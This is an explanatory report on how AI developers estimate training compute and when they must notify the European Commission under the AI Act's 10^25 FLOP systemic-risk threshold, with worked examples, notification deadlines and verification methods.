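Counting only the parameters active for each token puts DeepSeek-V3 at a third of the threshold, while counting all its parameters puts it at six times the threshold. The first method is correct, because an expert that doesn't process a token performs no operations on it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also puts DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, citing DeepSeek's report.

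The hardware method confirms this. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. Even in 8-bit format and at 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 14 months to perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations. They could perform 3.3 × 10^24 in about three weeks at 40% utilisation, or about seven weeks at 20%.

The AI Office's consultation draft defined *P* as the parameters "active per forward pass". The final guidelines define *P* as the total number of parameters and limit the shortcut to dense models, so a provider that applies it to a mixture-of-experts model will get the wrong answer. The correct method for such a model is the general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Because only active parameters are used in those operations, the result is 6 × active parameters × tokens, even though the final guidelines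 contain no instruction to use active parameters. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting only active parameters.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built a model by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The developers applied the hardware formula to each stage of their training and checked the result against 6*PD* with active parameters. Their total was about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding Qwen's original training. This looks plausible. They had at most 368 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and the final run lasted three weeks, so the total implies about 30% utilisation if all the chips ran throughout. With total parameters, they would have got about 1.1 × 10^25 and might have concluded that their additional training alone exceeded the threshold.

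Some of the most capable open-weight models still use mixture-of-experts designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with expert layers even at the start of the network, where DeepSeek-V3 had dense ones. These models also contain extra modules that learn to predict several tokens ahead. Developers may leave such modules out of the published parameter count, so a careful estimate should add the operations these modules perform during training.

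### A full example

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The company expects to train the model in 16-bit format on 8,192 H100s for 32 days, or about 2.76 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The hardware method gives:

8,192 × 2.76 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

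The two methods agree, and the training run is 10% below the threshold.

Now suppose that 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens are synthetic. The company generated 20 trillion tokens with an existing model of the same size, kept the best tenth and never published any of it. Because the data is private, the discarded tokens count as well. Generating text takes only a forward pass, so the multiplier is 2:

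2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP

| Stage | Tokens | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 20 trillion | 2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on all data | 15 trillion | 6 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | | **1.3 × 10^25** |

The model is above the threshold, although its training run alone is not. If the company had counted only the 2 trillion tokens it kept, generation would have added 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

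Each stage also needs its own utilisation figure. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, because a model produces one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. In this example, if utilisation during generation were 10%, the company would need about 11 million chip-hours to generate the synthetic data, compared with about 6 million for training. Applying the training run's 40% to the generation hours would give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for generation alone, four times the true figure, so the company would do better to count tokens for this stage.

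### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. Providers must document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

If the company in the example reports 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it is in effect saying the true figure is between 9.1 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25. The margin covers how far off an honest estimate may be, and doesn't allow a provider to calculate 1.3 × 10^25 and report 30% less. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below the threshold, which matters when a provider decides whether it must notify the Commission.

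The margin also limits how much a provider can guess. If it knows everything except utilisation and assumes 40%, its estimate is accurate enough only when the true utilisation is between 28% and 52%. This range is narrower than the one Erben and colleagues consider normal.

The AI Office's stricter draft presumed an approximation to be valid if it changed the final result by less than 5%. The simple formula would have narrowly failed that test for Llama 3.1 405B, because ignoring attention changes the result by more than 6%. Under the final rule, the provider of such a model can use the formula if the other errors in its estimate are small.

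### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The models came from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap must have been considerably larger for some models. An earlier study they cite found that the methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most, even when researchers have to guess some inputs.

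A 1.4-fold gap between the methods can exceed the Commission's margin. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.12 × 10^25. If the provider reports the lower figure and the higher one is correct, its estimate is off by 40%, outside the margin. If it reports the higher figure and the lower one is correct, the estimate is off by 29%, just inside the margin. Providers should be able to estimate more accurately than this because they have complete records of their own training, while the comparison relied on what developers had chosen to publish.

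Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that the regulator compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. They prefer the geometric mean to an ordinary average because it differs from both estimates by the same ratio. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their geometric mean is within about 18% of each, which would fit inside the 30% margin.

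The study is inconsistent on this point, because its annex recommends the harmonic mean instead. The harmonic mean is lower whenever the estimates differ, which could change the outcome near the threshold. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24.

More basically, averaging makes sense only when both estimates contain random errors, not when one is wrong. If a provider's chip records include exempt work, or if it used total parameters for a mixture-of-experts model, averaging reduces the error without removing it. A large gap between the two estimates is more useful as a sign that something needs explaining, and Erben and colleagues recommend using it that way.

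The two estimates must also be independent for the comparison to reveal errors, and often they are not. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by counting how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiplying by 6*P* to get operations per second, and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If a provider puts that figure into the hardware formula, the chips, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving 6*PD*. The two methods will then agree exactly even if the parameter count is wrong. An independent check requires measuring utilisation another way, such as with the performance counters built into the chips.

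The Commission did not adopt dual reporting or the geometric mean, and a provider can satisfy the guidelines with a single estimate. Erben and colleagues would mainly rely on the hardware method if they had to choose one, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. But they also advise against rules that exclude particular techniques, as the Commission's rules do, because only the architecture method can assign operations to each technique. Most providers will therefore find it easier to apply the architecture method to each stage that counts and use chip records to check that the total is realistic.

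## Tracking compute and recognising when notification is due

A provider can keep to the two-week deadline for notification only if it follows its compute from the planning stage onwards.

The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider should closely monitor the compute it has used and still expects to use, during training and for the rest of the model's life. A provider near the threshold thus needs three figures: the original estimate, the running total and the latest forecast of the final total.

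### What a developer needs to record

The Act requires part of this record. Annex XI requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to include the computational resources used for training, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source providers that are exempt from this duty still have to know their compute, because the exemption no longer applies once a model reaches the threshold.

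Annex XI covers compute that a developer has already used, so it does not supply the forecast. Erben and colleagues give a fuller list of records that providers should keep:

- the cluster used for each phase of training, including the number and type of chips
- utilisation, both as predicted from small test runs and as measured
- the estimation method and its assumptions
- the duration of training
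- the model's architecture, including its parameter count and which parameters are active.

For more complicated training, they also recommend diagrams of how data moves between phases, statistics on token counts and text lengths, and a formula for each phase that refers to the supporting records. Their example of good technical documentation is Meta's Llama 3 paper, although it lacks a specific timeline and full information about the training data.

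Logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, supply the chip-hours for the hardware method. They can be hard to manage on a large cluster because hardware fails often, about every 30 minutes with 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept aggregate figures, such as the average number of chips in use, average utilisation and total running time. A developer may still need the detailed logs to separate exempt work from work that counts.

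Token counts are the main input to the architecture method. They need to include text that the developer generated and discarded as well as text it trained on, because discarded private data counts towards the threshold. If the developer deletes rejected samples without recording how many there were, that number will be difficult to recover later.

Developers also need to know which checkpoint came from which. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. If a run fails, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps lost since then. The chip logs include the lost steps as well as the repeated ones. Under the Commission's general rule, the lost steps probably don't count, because they contribute nothing to the final model. If a developer starts a new model from an old checkpoint, it has to add the compute used to train that checkpoint to the new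 model's total.

The main industry guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The Forum, an association of large AI developers, suggests that companies can start with a rough estimate based on hardware to identify which models need attention, then calculate more precisely where necessary. This suits the AI Act well because a rough figure is enough for a model far from the threshold, at 10^24 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but not for one just below it, at 9 × 10^24.

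The Frontier Model Forum would leave out all compute spent on discarded branches, meaning versions of a model that the developer abandons. The Commission's stricter rules count the compute used to generate private training data for the final model, even if an abandoned version generated it. A company that built its tracking system around the industry guidance may therefore need to review abandoned versions it had excluded from its count.

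Companies publish little about which of their teams keep these records. Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to account carefully for its compute because compute is so expensive, but they acknowledge that development processes are largely proprietary and that they relied partly on informal conversations with company employees. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company also collects usage data for billing and performance monitoring.

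Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to make sure their documentation is complete, up to date and internally consistent before the AI Office examines it. The 10^23 FLOP criterion and the systemic-risk threshold are based on different compute counts, so a provider should label each compute figure with the definition used to calculate it.

### When later work belongs to the same model

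Developers rarely stop working on a model when they release it. They may fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with other versions or train it to use new tools. The European Commission accepts that this makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, belongs to the same model.

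A provider can do small experimental runs before the large run without starting the model's lifecycle. Work a contractor does for the provider is part of the lifecycle, so a provider cannot create a separate model by outsourcing its fine-tuning. Changes made by an independent company fall under different rules.

The lifecycle determines which later work belongs to a model, but the compute count can also include work done before the lifecycle begins. For example, if a company generates private synthetic data in January and the lifecycle begins with pre-training in March, the January compute still counts.

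It can also be unclear whether a long period of further training continues the old model or is a new large pre-training run. This makes little difference to the total, because the provider adds the new compute to the old if it is the same model, and the rule on reused weights produces the same sum if it is a new model built on existing weights. The distinction matters more for other questions, such as whether a model that the provider has already notified needs a new notification.

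Compute is harder to count when a provider trains several versions of a model from the same base. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to make a programming version and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to make a conversational one. Each version has a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, but the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25. Since the Commission regards both versions as one model, a provider could read the guidelines as requiring it to count the combined total.

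However, the Commission's general rule counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the conversation training contributed nothing to the programming version. Counting each branch separately seems the better reading, because no version benefited from all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company later merged the two versions, the combined model would clearly exceed the threshold, even counting the shared base only once.

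The Frontier Model Forum also treats versions separately, but wants to limit the paperwork. If several versions of one base model exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one per period, such as every six months. The Commission's broad definition may have a similar effect, since one notification would presumably cover the whole family of versions, but the provider must still keep its documentation current as the family grows.

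### When it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold

Under Article 52(1), the two-week notification period starts either when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". In ordinary language, the quoted words suggest that someone actually knows and that the outcome is close to certain.

The European Commission applies a looser test. It says that notification may be due before training is complete if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. On this reading, a provider can be late even if nobody in the company did the calculation, because it should have worked out the result. The model need only be likely to meet the requirement, and the Commission does not say how likely. A court could decide that this test goes beyond the wording of the Act.

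Recital 112 gives the Commission some support, because it assumes that providers "are able to know" from their planning whether a model will meet the threshold. The recital, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, also explains that early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which models are about to reach the market and lets providers begin discussions with it. Early notice is especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to apply once anyone can download the weights.

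The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before pre-training, which gives this vague test a definite reference point. A provider that calculates 2 × 10^25 FLOP can hardly claim afterwards that it didn't know. Delaying the calculation gains it little, because the test covers what it could reasonably have foreseen from its chip allocation and training plan.

The Act requires notification "without delay" and within two weeks at the latest, so a provider that has all its figures ready on the first day should not wait until the fourteenth.

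Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify whose knowledge counts within a company. A research team might decide to extend a training run weeks before the legal department hears about it. Since the duty falls on the company as a whole, it would be risky to assume that the two-week notification period starts only when the lawyers find out. It is safer for the people who approve large training jobs to check the forecast total compute each time.

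### The Joint Research Centre study's view of timing

Erben and colleagues divided development into six stages and considered what a developer knows about its compute at each one:

| Stage | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Maximum available compute and a rough idea of the model's size |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count and amount of data |
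| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and allocated chips |
| Start of training | First day | Actual chip use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute |

They recommend starting the notification period when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then the developer can estimate compute with high confidence but has not yet used most of it. An earlier notice would give the regulator more time to prepare, but the estimate would be less certain.

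The study gives inconsistent timings for this moment. Its table puts it between a few days and two weeks before training. Its summary says developers usually have enough certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, but recommends a first notification when they settle the allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before the run. According to the table, a developer would still be running scaling experiments at that point. All these timings are rough because little public information was available about how companies work.

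The difference affects whether the Commission hears about a model before training starts. Suppose a company commits its chips five days before a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then takes the full two weeks to notify. Its notice would arrive on about the ninth day of training, after the run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A notice three weeks before the start would avoid this.

Erben and colleagues also propose a series of filings: a short early notice, a more detailed submission when training is complete, and another when the developer finalises the model. The early notice would be of limited use for assessing risk because there would be no trained model to test. The Commission has not adopted this schedule, although the AI Office expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests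 voluntary disclosure, in which companies could tell the public or trusted partners the expected dates and compute of a frontier training run before it begins.

The study's stages fit a model with one main training run. If a developer trains a model continuously, there may be no single moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the period should then start when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined time. They don't specify that time, and the Commission's guidelines contain no equivalent rule.

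### A run planned at 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company approves a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March and begins it on 1 April. Even if the run uses 30% less compute than planned, it will use 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. The company knows this by 1 March at the latest, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March.

At a steady pace, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP around 1 May. If the period started only then, the notice would be due in mid-May. The words "it becomes known" therefore bring the deadline forward by two months.

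It is less clear whether the period could have started before 1 March. The company may have reserved the chips the previous autumn, while it was still choosing between a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and one of 4 × 10^25. Both options were well above the threshold, so under the Commission's test, the company could arguably foresee crossing it as soon as it expected to go ahead with either.

However, companies often change or cancel plans at that stage. The study describes uncertainty during infrastructure planning as very high, and the guidelines do not cover what should happen to a notification if the company abandons the run. A cautious company would count the notification period from its first serious estimate above the threshold or from budget approval, whichever came first.

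### An estimate just below the threshold

In the earlier worked example, a company plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Without any private synthetic data, its estimate is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's 30% margin gives a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true figure could be above the threshold.

The European Commission bases its instructions on the estimated value. An estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 is below the threshold, so the company doesn't have to notify yet but must monitor its compute closely. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 would require notification, even though the true figure might be as low as 7.7 × 10^24.

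The broader test of what is "reasonably likely" makes this less certain. If every value in the company's range were equally likely, there would be about a 31% chance the model exceeded the threshold. If the range covered 95% of a normal distribution around the estimate, the chance would be about 23%. The Commission has not said whether a chance of about one in four counts as "reasonably likely". Its specific instruction about the estimated value is probably the better guide, since otherwise many providers with estimates below the threshold would have to notify.

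The company can rely on 9.0 × 10^24 only if that is its best estimate. The simple formula leaves out attention, which added about 7% for Llama 3.1 405B and would bring this model to about 9.6 × 10^24. The forecast must also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Omissions like these make the estimate too low, so a provider that knows about them can't treat them as random errors that might cancel out.

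During training, the company can count tokens as the model processes them, which removes some of the uncertainty. Suppose the developers planned to train on 15 trillion tokens and, after 10 trillion, decide to add another 2 trillion to the total. For simplicity, the table excludes compute from attention and later training.

| Point in the project | Used so far | Still expected | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|
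| Before pre-training | 0 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| After 10 trillion tokens, original plan | 6.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| After 10 trillion tokens, extended plan | 6.0 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |

The two-week notification period starts when the company decides to extend training, even though training has used only 60% of the threshold by then. A log of past use alone would not show that the threshold will be crossed. Changing the speed of training does not affect total compute if the model and the number of tokens stay the same.

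If the final estimate remains slightly below 10^25 FLOP, the company has no duty to notify based on its own figure, but the AI Office might calculate a higher one. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation during training, so the company can discuss its estimation method with the office before a dispute arises.

### A model that crosses the threshold through later reinforcement learning

When legislators drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would then have used at most about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Reasoning training and synthetic data can now take a much larger share. If post-training accounts for 20% of the total, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, the same model reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

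Suppose a company has such a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and begins 15 days of reinforcement learning that uses 10^23 FLOP a day, including the compute for generating the model's attempts. The expected total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. On day 12, the results are still improving, so the team extends the training to 30 days, which raises the expected total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two weeks start on day 12, when the team makes its decision, so the notification is due by day 26. The model reaches the threshold on day 20. A company can therefore meet the outer deadline and still notify the Commission after the model has crossed the threshold.

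The guidelines specify when to make a new estimate before the large pre-training run, but not before reinforcement learning, so the provider has to rely on its general duty to monitor expected compute use. That is harder for reinforcement learning because compute depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are, and a team may intend to continue for as long as the model improves. Erben and colleagues also point out that large-scale post-training can take less preparation, since the architecture already exists and the developer may need fewer test runs. A provider can therefore cross the threshold soon after deciding to start such training.

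A provider might instead plan small monthly updates of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Starting from 8 × 10^24, the total would reach 10^25 after ten months. If the provider has approved a full year of updates, it could arguably foresee from the start that the model would cross the threshold. This is less clear if it approves each update separately, and neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how far ahead it must look.

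Updates after release matter only if such training counts towards the threshold, which is likely on the Commission's reading but not certain.

### Models that companies use only internally

The European Commission describes early notification as applying to models that a provider trains "with a view to placing" them on the market. If a company plans an EU release, using the model internally first does not delay the deadline. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Under today's rules, the notice for such a model would depend on its planned compute, not its release date. Internal use raises a separate question only when a company has no plan to release the model in the EU or has not decided whether to.

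The Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes internal use that is essential to serving others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens a company's job applicants in the EU would probably qualify because it affects their rights. A model that runs an essential part of a service for customers might also qualify. It is harder to say whether a model that only helps engineers write code is "essential" to the products they build.

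*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act most clearly covers internal use of a model through the tools that companies build around it. A model needs software, permissions and access to data before it can do much useful work, and adding these turns it into an AI system. Under recital 97, putting that system into service counts as placing the model on the market, and the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. An internal coding assistant used by staff in an EU office could bring the underlying model within the Act.

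There are also good arguments that the Act does not cover models used only inside the company that built them. Article 2 applies the Act to AI systems that providers place on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose models only when providers place them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In ordinary language, a company that lets its own employees use a model has not placed it on any market. Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act might then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. He still considers the question open.

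### The research exemption

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system only if its provider developed it "specifically" for scientific research and development and uses it for that "sole purpose". A company might argue that an internal model qualifies because it is only for research, but the exemption is narrow and doesn't cover a model that also writes product code.

Pistillo argues that even a model used only for AI research may fall outside the exemption. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither, so he draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research is carried out under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop products or improve production.

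For AI, this would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so that they can study the fault in a controlled setting. It could also exempt a small model built to study how neural networks work internally. It would not exempt a model that a company uses to find better training methods for its next product. That seems reasonable, but the comparison has limits. Pistillo notes that some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and that the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without reference to scale. A large training run therefore isn't automatically product-oriented.

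Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Read literally, this could exclude the training run itself, and with it any duty to notify before release. The words "it becomes known that it will be met" in Article 52 would then have very little effect. The two provisions are easier to reconcile if development is generally outside the Act but a provider that intends to release the model must still give the advance notice that Article 52 specifically requires.

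### Models limited to selected partners or withheld from the EU

A model can be on the EU market even if access to it is restricted. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when its developer first makes it available in the EU to another company that may build on it. The Commission sets no minimum number of customers, and copying the model onto one customer's computers can be enough.

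A developer that wants to stay out of scope has to exclude the EU clearly. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. The Commission would normally treat the American developer as the provider. If the developer had unequivocally prohibited distribution and use in the EU, including in other companies' products, the Canadian company would become the provider instead and would have to find out how much compute was used to train the model.

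A company might also train a model above the threshold for use outside the EU, then decide a year later to release it in the EU. The two-week notification period in Article 52(1) starts when the model meets the requirement or the provider knows that it will, and in this case both happened long before the decision. Treating the company as a year late would make little sense, because it had no duty to notify at the time. The period should presumably start when the company decides on an EU release, but the guidelines don't address this.

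In 2026, the American developer Anthropic released its frontier model Claude Mythos only to vetted partners under its Project Glasswing programme, partly to reduce the risk of misuse for cybercrime. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq compares this with the staged access and user vetting suggested in EU guidance on reducing systemic risk. Such measures can help a provider meet its duties, but they don't remove those duties. If a model like Mythos exceeds the threshold and even one commercial partner can use it in the EU, the limited release is no reason to withhold notification.

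Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* argues that if a developer has no EU partner but plans to release its model in the EU, the AI Office has legal means of gaining some oversight of the model before it reaches the EU market. This fits the Commission's view that notification can be due while a model is still in training.

Letting a public authority test a model may not amount to commercial supply, so it would not necessarily place the model on the market. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but on 1 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to effective access, following a US export ban (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). An export ban would not necessarily remove the duty to notify if the developer still intended to release the model in the EU once the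 ban ended.

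## Filing the notification and how the Commission can check it

Once a provider knows its model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to send the Commission its compute estimate and explain how it calculated the figure. The filing is short, but checking it is much harder because the company that trained the model holds nearly all the evidence.

### What the notification contains

When the 10^25 FLOP threshold triggers a notification, the European Commission asks for two items in particular:

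- the estimated compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of the estimation method, including any approximations the provider made where it lacked precise information.

The company in the earlier worked example plans to use 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 4.0 × 10^24 for generating private synthetic data, so it would report 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. In its description, the company would explain that it multiplied parameters by tokens, used 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for generation, and included the generated text it discarded. It should also mention that this formula ignores attention.

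Reporting two significant figures suggests more precision than the estimate has, given that the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Rounding can also make a model just above the threshold appear to be exactly at it, where the presumption doesn't apply. For example, an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25. Adding the unrounded figure would avoid this.

Article 52(1) requires "the information necessary to demonstrate" that the model meets the requirement. The Commission's list interprets that wording modestly, because a description of a method doesn't prove that the inputs are right. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for enough evidence to let the regulator validate the estimate. The provider would submit details of the cluster and its expected utilisation, its shortest and longest planned training times, a timeline with milestones, and the hardware failure rate it expects.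 The Commission can ask for such material later, but a provider that follows the guidelines need not include it in the initial notification.

A provider that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk must send its arguments with the notification. Article 52(2) mentions no later opportunity, so the provider has to prepare them within the same two weeks, possibly before it has a trained model to test.

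### Who files, and how

The provider or its authorised representative in the EU can file the notification. The European Commission requires them to use EU SEND, a secure platform for exchanging documents, and has published technical guidance on how to use it. In August 2025, when the duty was new, the Commission had just told providers to contact the AI Office.

A provider outside the EU needs a representative only by the time it places the model on the market, so it may not have one when notification is due. It would then have to file the notification itself.

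Providers also use EU SEND for other documents, several of which follow from the notification:

| Document | Who sends it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, with any arguments against classification | Provider of a model above the threshold | Without delay, and within two weeks |
| Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter | Within five business days of confirming it |
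| Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | Normally by the time of release |
| Report on other means of compliance | Providers that have not signed the Code | No date in the guidelines |
| Serious incident report | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| Request to reassess a designation | Provider of a designated model | Six months after designation at the earliest |

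The Safety and Security Framework sets out how a company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. Under the Code, a signatory must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. If a company notifies the Commission on 15 March of a training run that starts on 1 April, it has until 12 April to confirm the framework, when training may already have been under way for 11 days. This deadline mainly affects companies training their first model above the threshold, since others should already have a framework. The Model Report explains how the company applied its framework to a single model.

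Providers that have not signed the Code have no such timetable, but the European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta had not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

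The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets procedural rules for model evaluations and fines. Under this regulation, time limits in the AI Act start on the working day after the event that triggers them. If a company approved a large training run on a Friday, its two weeks to notify would start on Monday. However, the regulation's stated scope does not include notifications, so this rule may not apply to them. Even if it does, the company would still have to notify without delay.

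The same regulation requires a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The Commission considers a document received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. If it can't open the file or verify the signature, it treats the document as not received and gives the sender a chance to correct the problem. If these rules do cover notifications, a provider that files on the last day risks missing the deadline.

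### Models already in progress in August 2025

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, when some models above the threshold were already finished, in training or planned. If a provider intended to release such a model after that date, the European Commission expected a notification within two weeks, by about 16 August 2025. The Commission could not yet fine providers for missing this deadline, but it stressed that the duty still applied. It could already take decisions under Article 52, such as rejecting a provider's arguments or designating a model.

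The Commission was more flexible about the other duties. It asked providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and it promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model with systemic risk.

Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's obligations in general, so the extension presumably covers notification. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is well above the threshold but came out in July 2024, so Meta may not have to notify the Commission of it until 2027.

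### The public list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but sets no date for the first version. As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a list or announced how many notifications it had received, or for which models.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and discussed compliance with them. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler. The AI Office must therefore have its own working list of these providers. The list may include around ten companies, the number that Henna Virkkunen,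 the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave for recipients of the safety questions, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports.

Publishing the list would make enforcement easier, because researchers, competitors and employees could see when a model was missing from it. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider failed to notify the Commission or notified it and then persuaded it that the model poses no systemic risk. Even a complete list would not have to include compute figures, because Article 52(6) requires only a list of models.

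### Checking a declared figure

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties could understate its compute or fail to report a model. Understating compute in a notification gains little, because a provider that files one already concedes that the model is above the threshold. It might help if the provider also contests the classification, since the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Providers have a stronger incentive to calculate a figure just below 10^25 FLOP and not file.

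The Commission would then have to start from the model's technical documentation, which open-source providers below the threshold may not have. If the model's weights are public, anyone can still count its parameters. The missing figure is usually the amount of training data.

The easiest check is to compare the provider's estimate with one from a different method. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible, because the Commission can demand the inputs to both the hardware and architecture formulas. It could also make a separate estimate from the energy used in training.

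Suppose a provider declares 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and says it trained the model on 8,192 H100s for 32 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the run should take about 8.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the documentation shows 20 gigawatt-hours, then at the same efficiency, that would be enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. Failed experiments and other exempt work also use electricity and might explain the difference, but the Commission would have good reason to ask for the chip logs.

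It is harder to say how large a gap should count as evidence against a provider. Erben and colleagues give a more than tenfold difference as an example of an implausible gap. A tenfold cutoff would miss a provider that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24, which is less than a sixfold difference. But a very strict cutoff would produce false alarms, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

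Comparing estimates also doesn't work if a provider falsifies all its records consistently, because the three estimates will still agree if it reports half its actual token count, chip-hours and energy consumption. Comparing its records with those of similar companies might expose this, but the study concludes that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

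When a developer rents chips, the cloud company's usage records could provide more independent evidence. They show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and how the chips were connected. If a customer used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks, it probably carried out a large training run.

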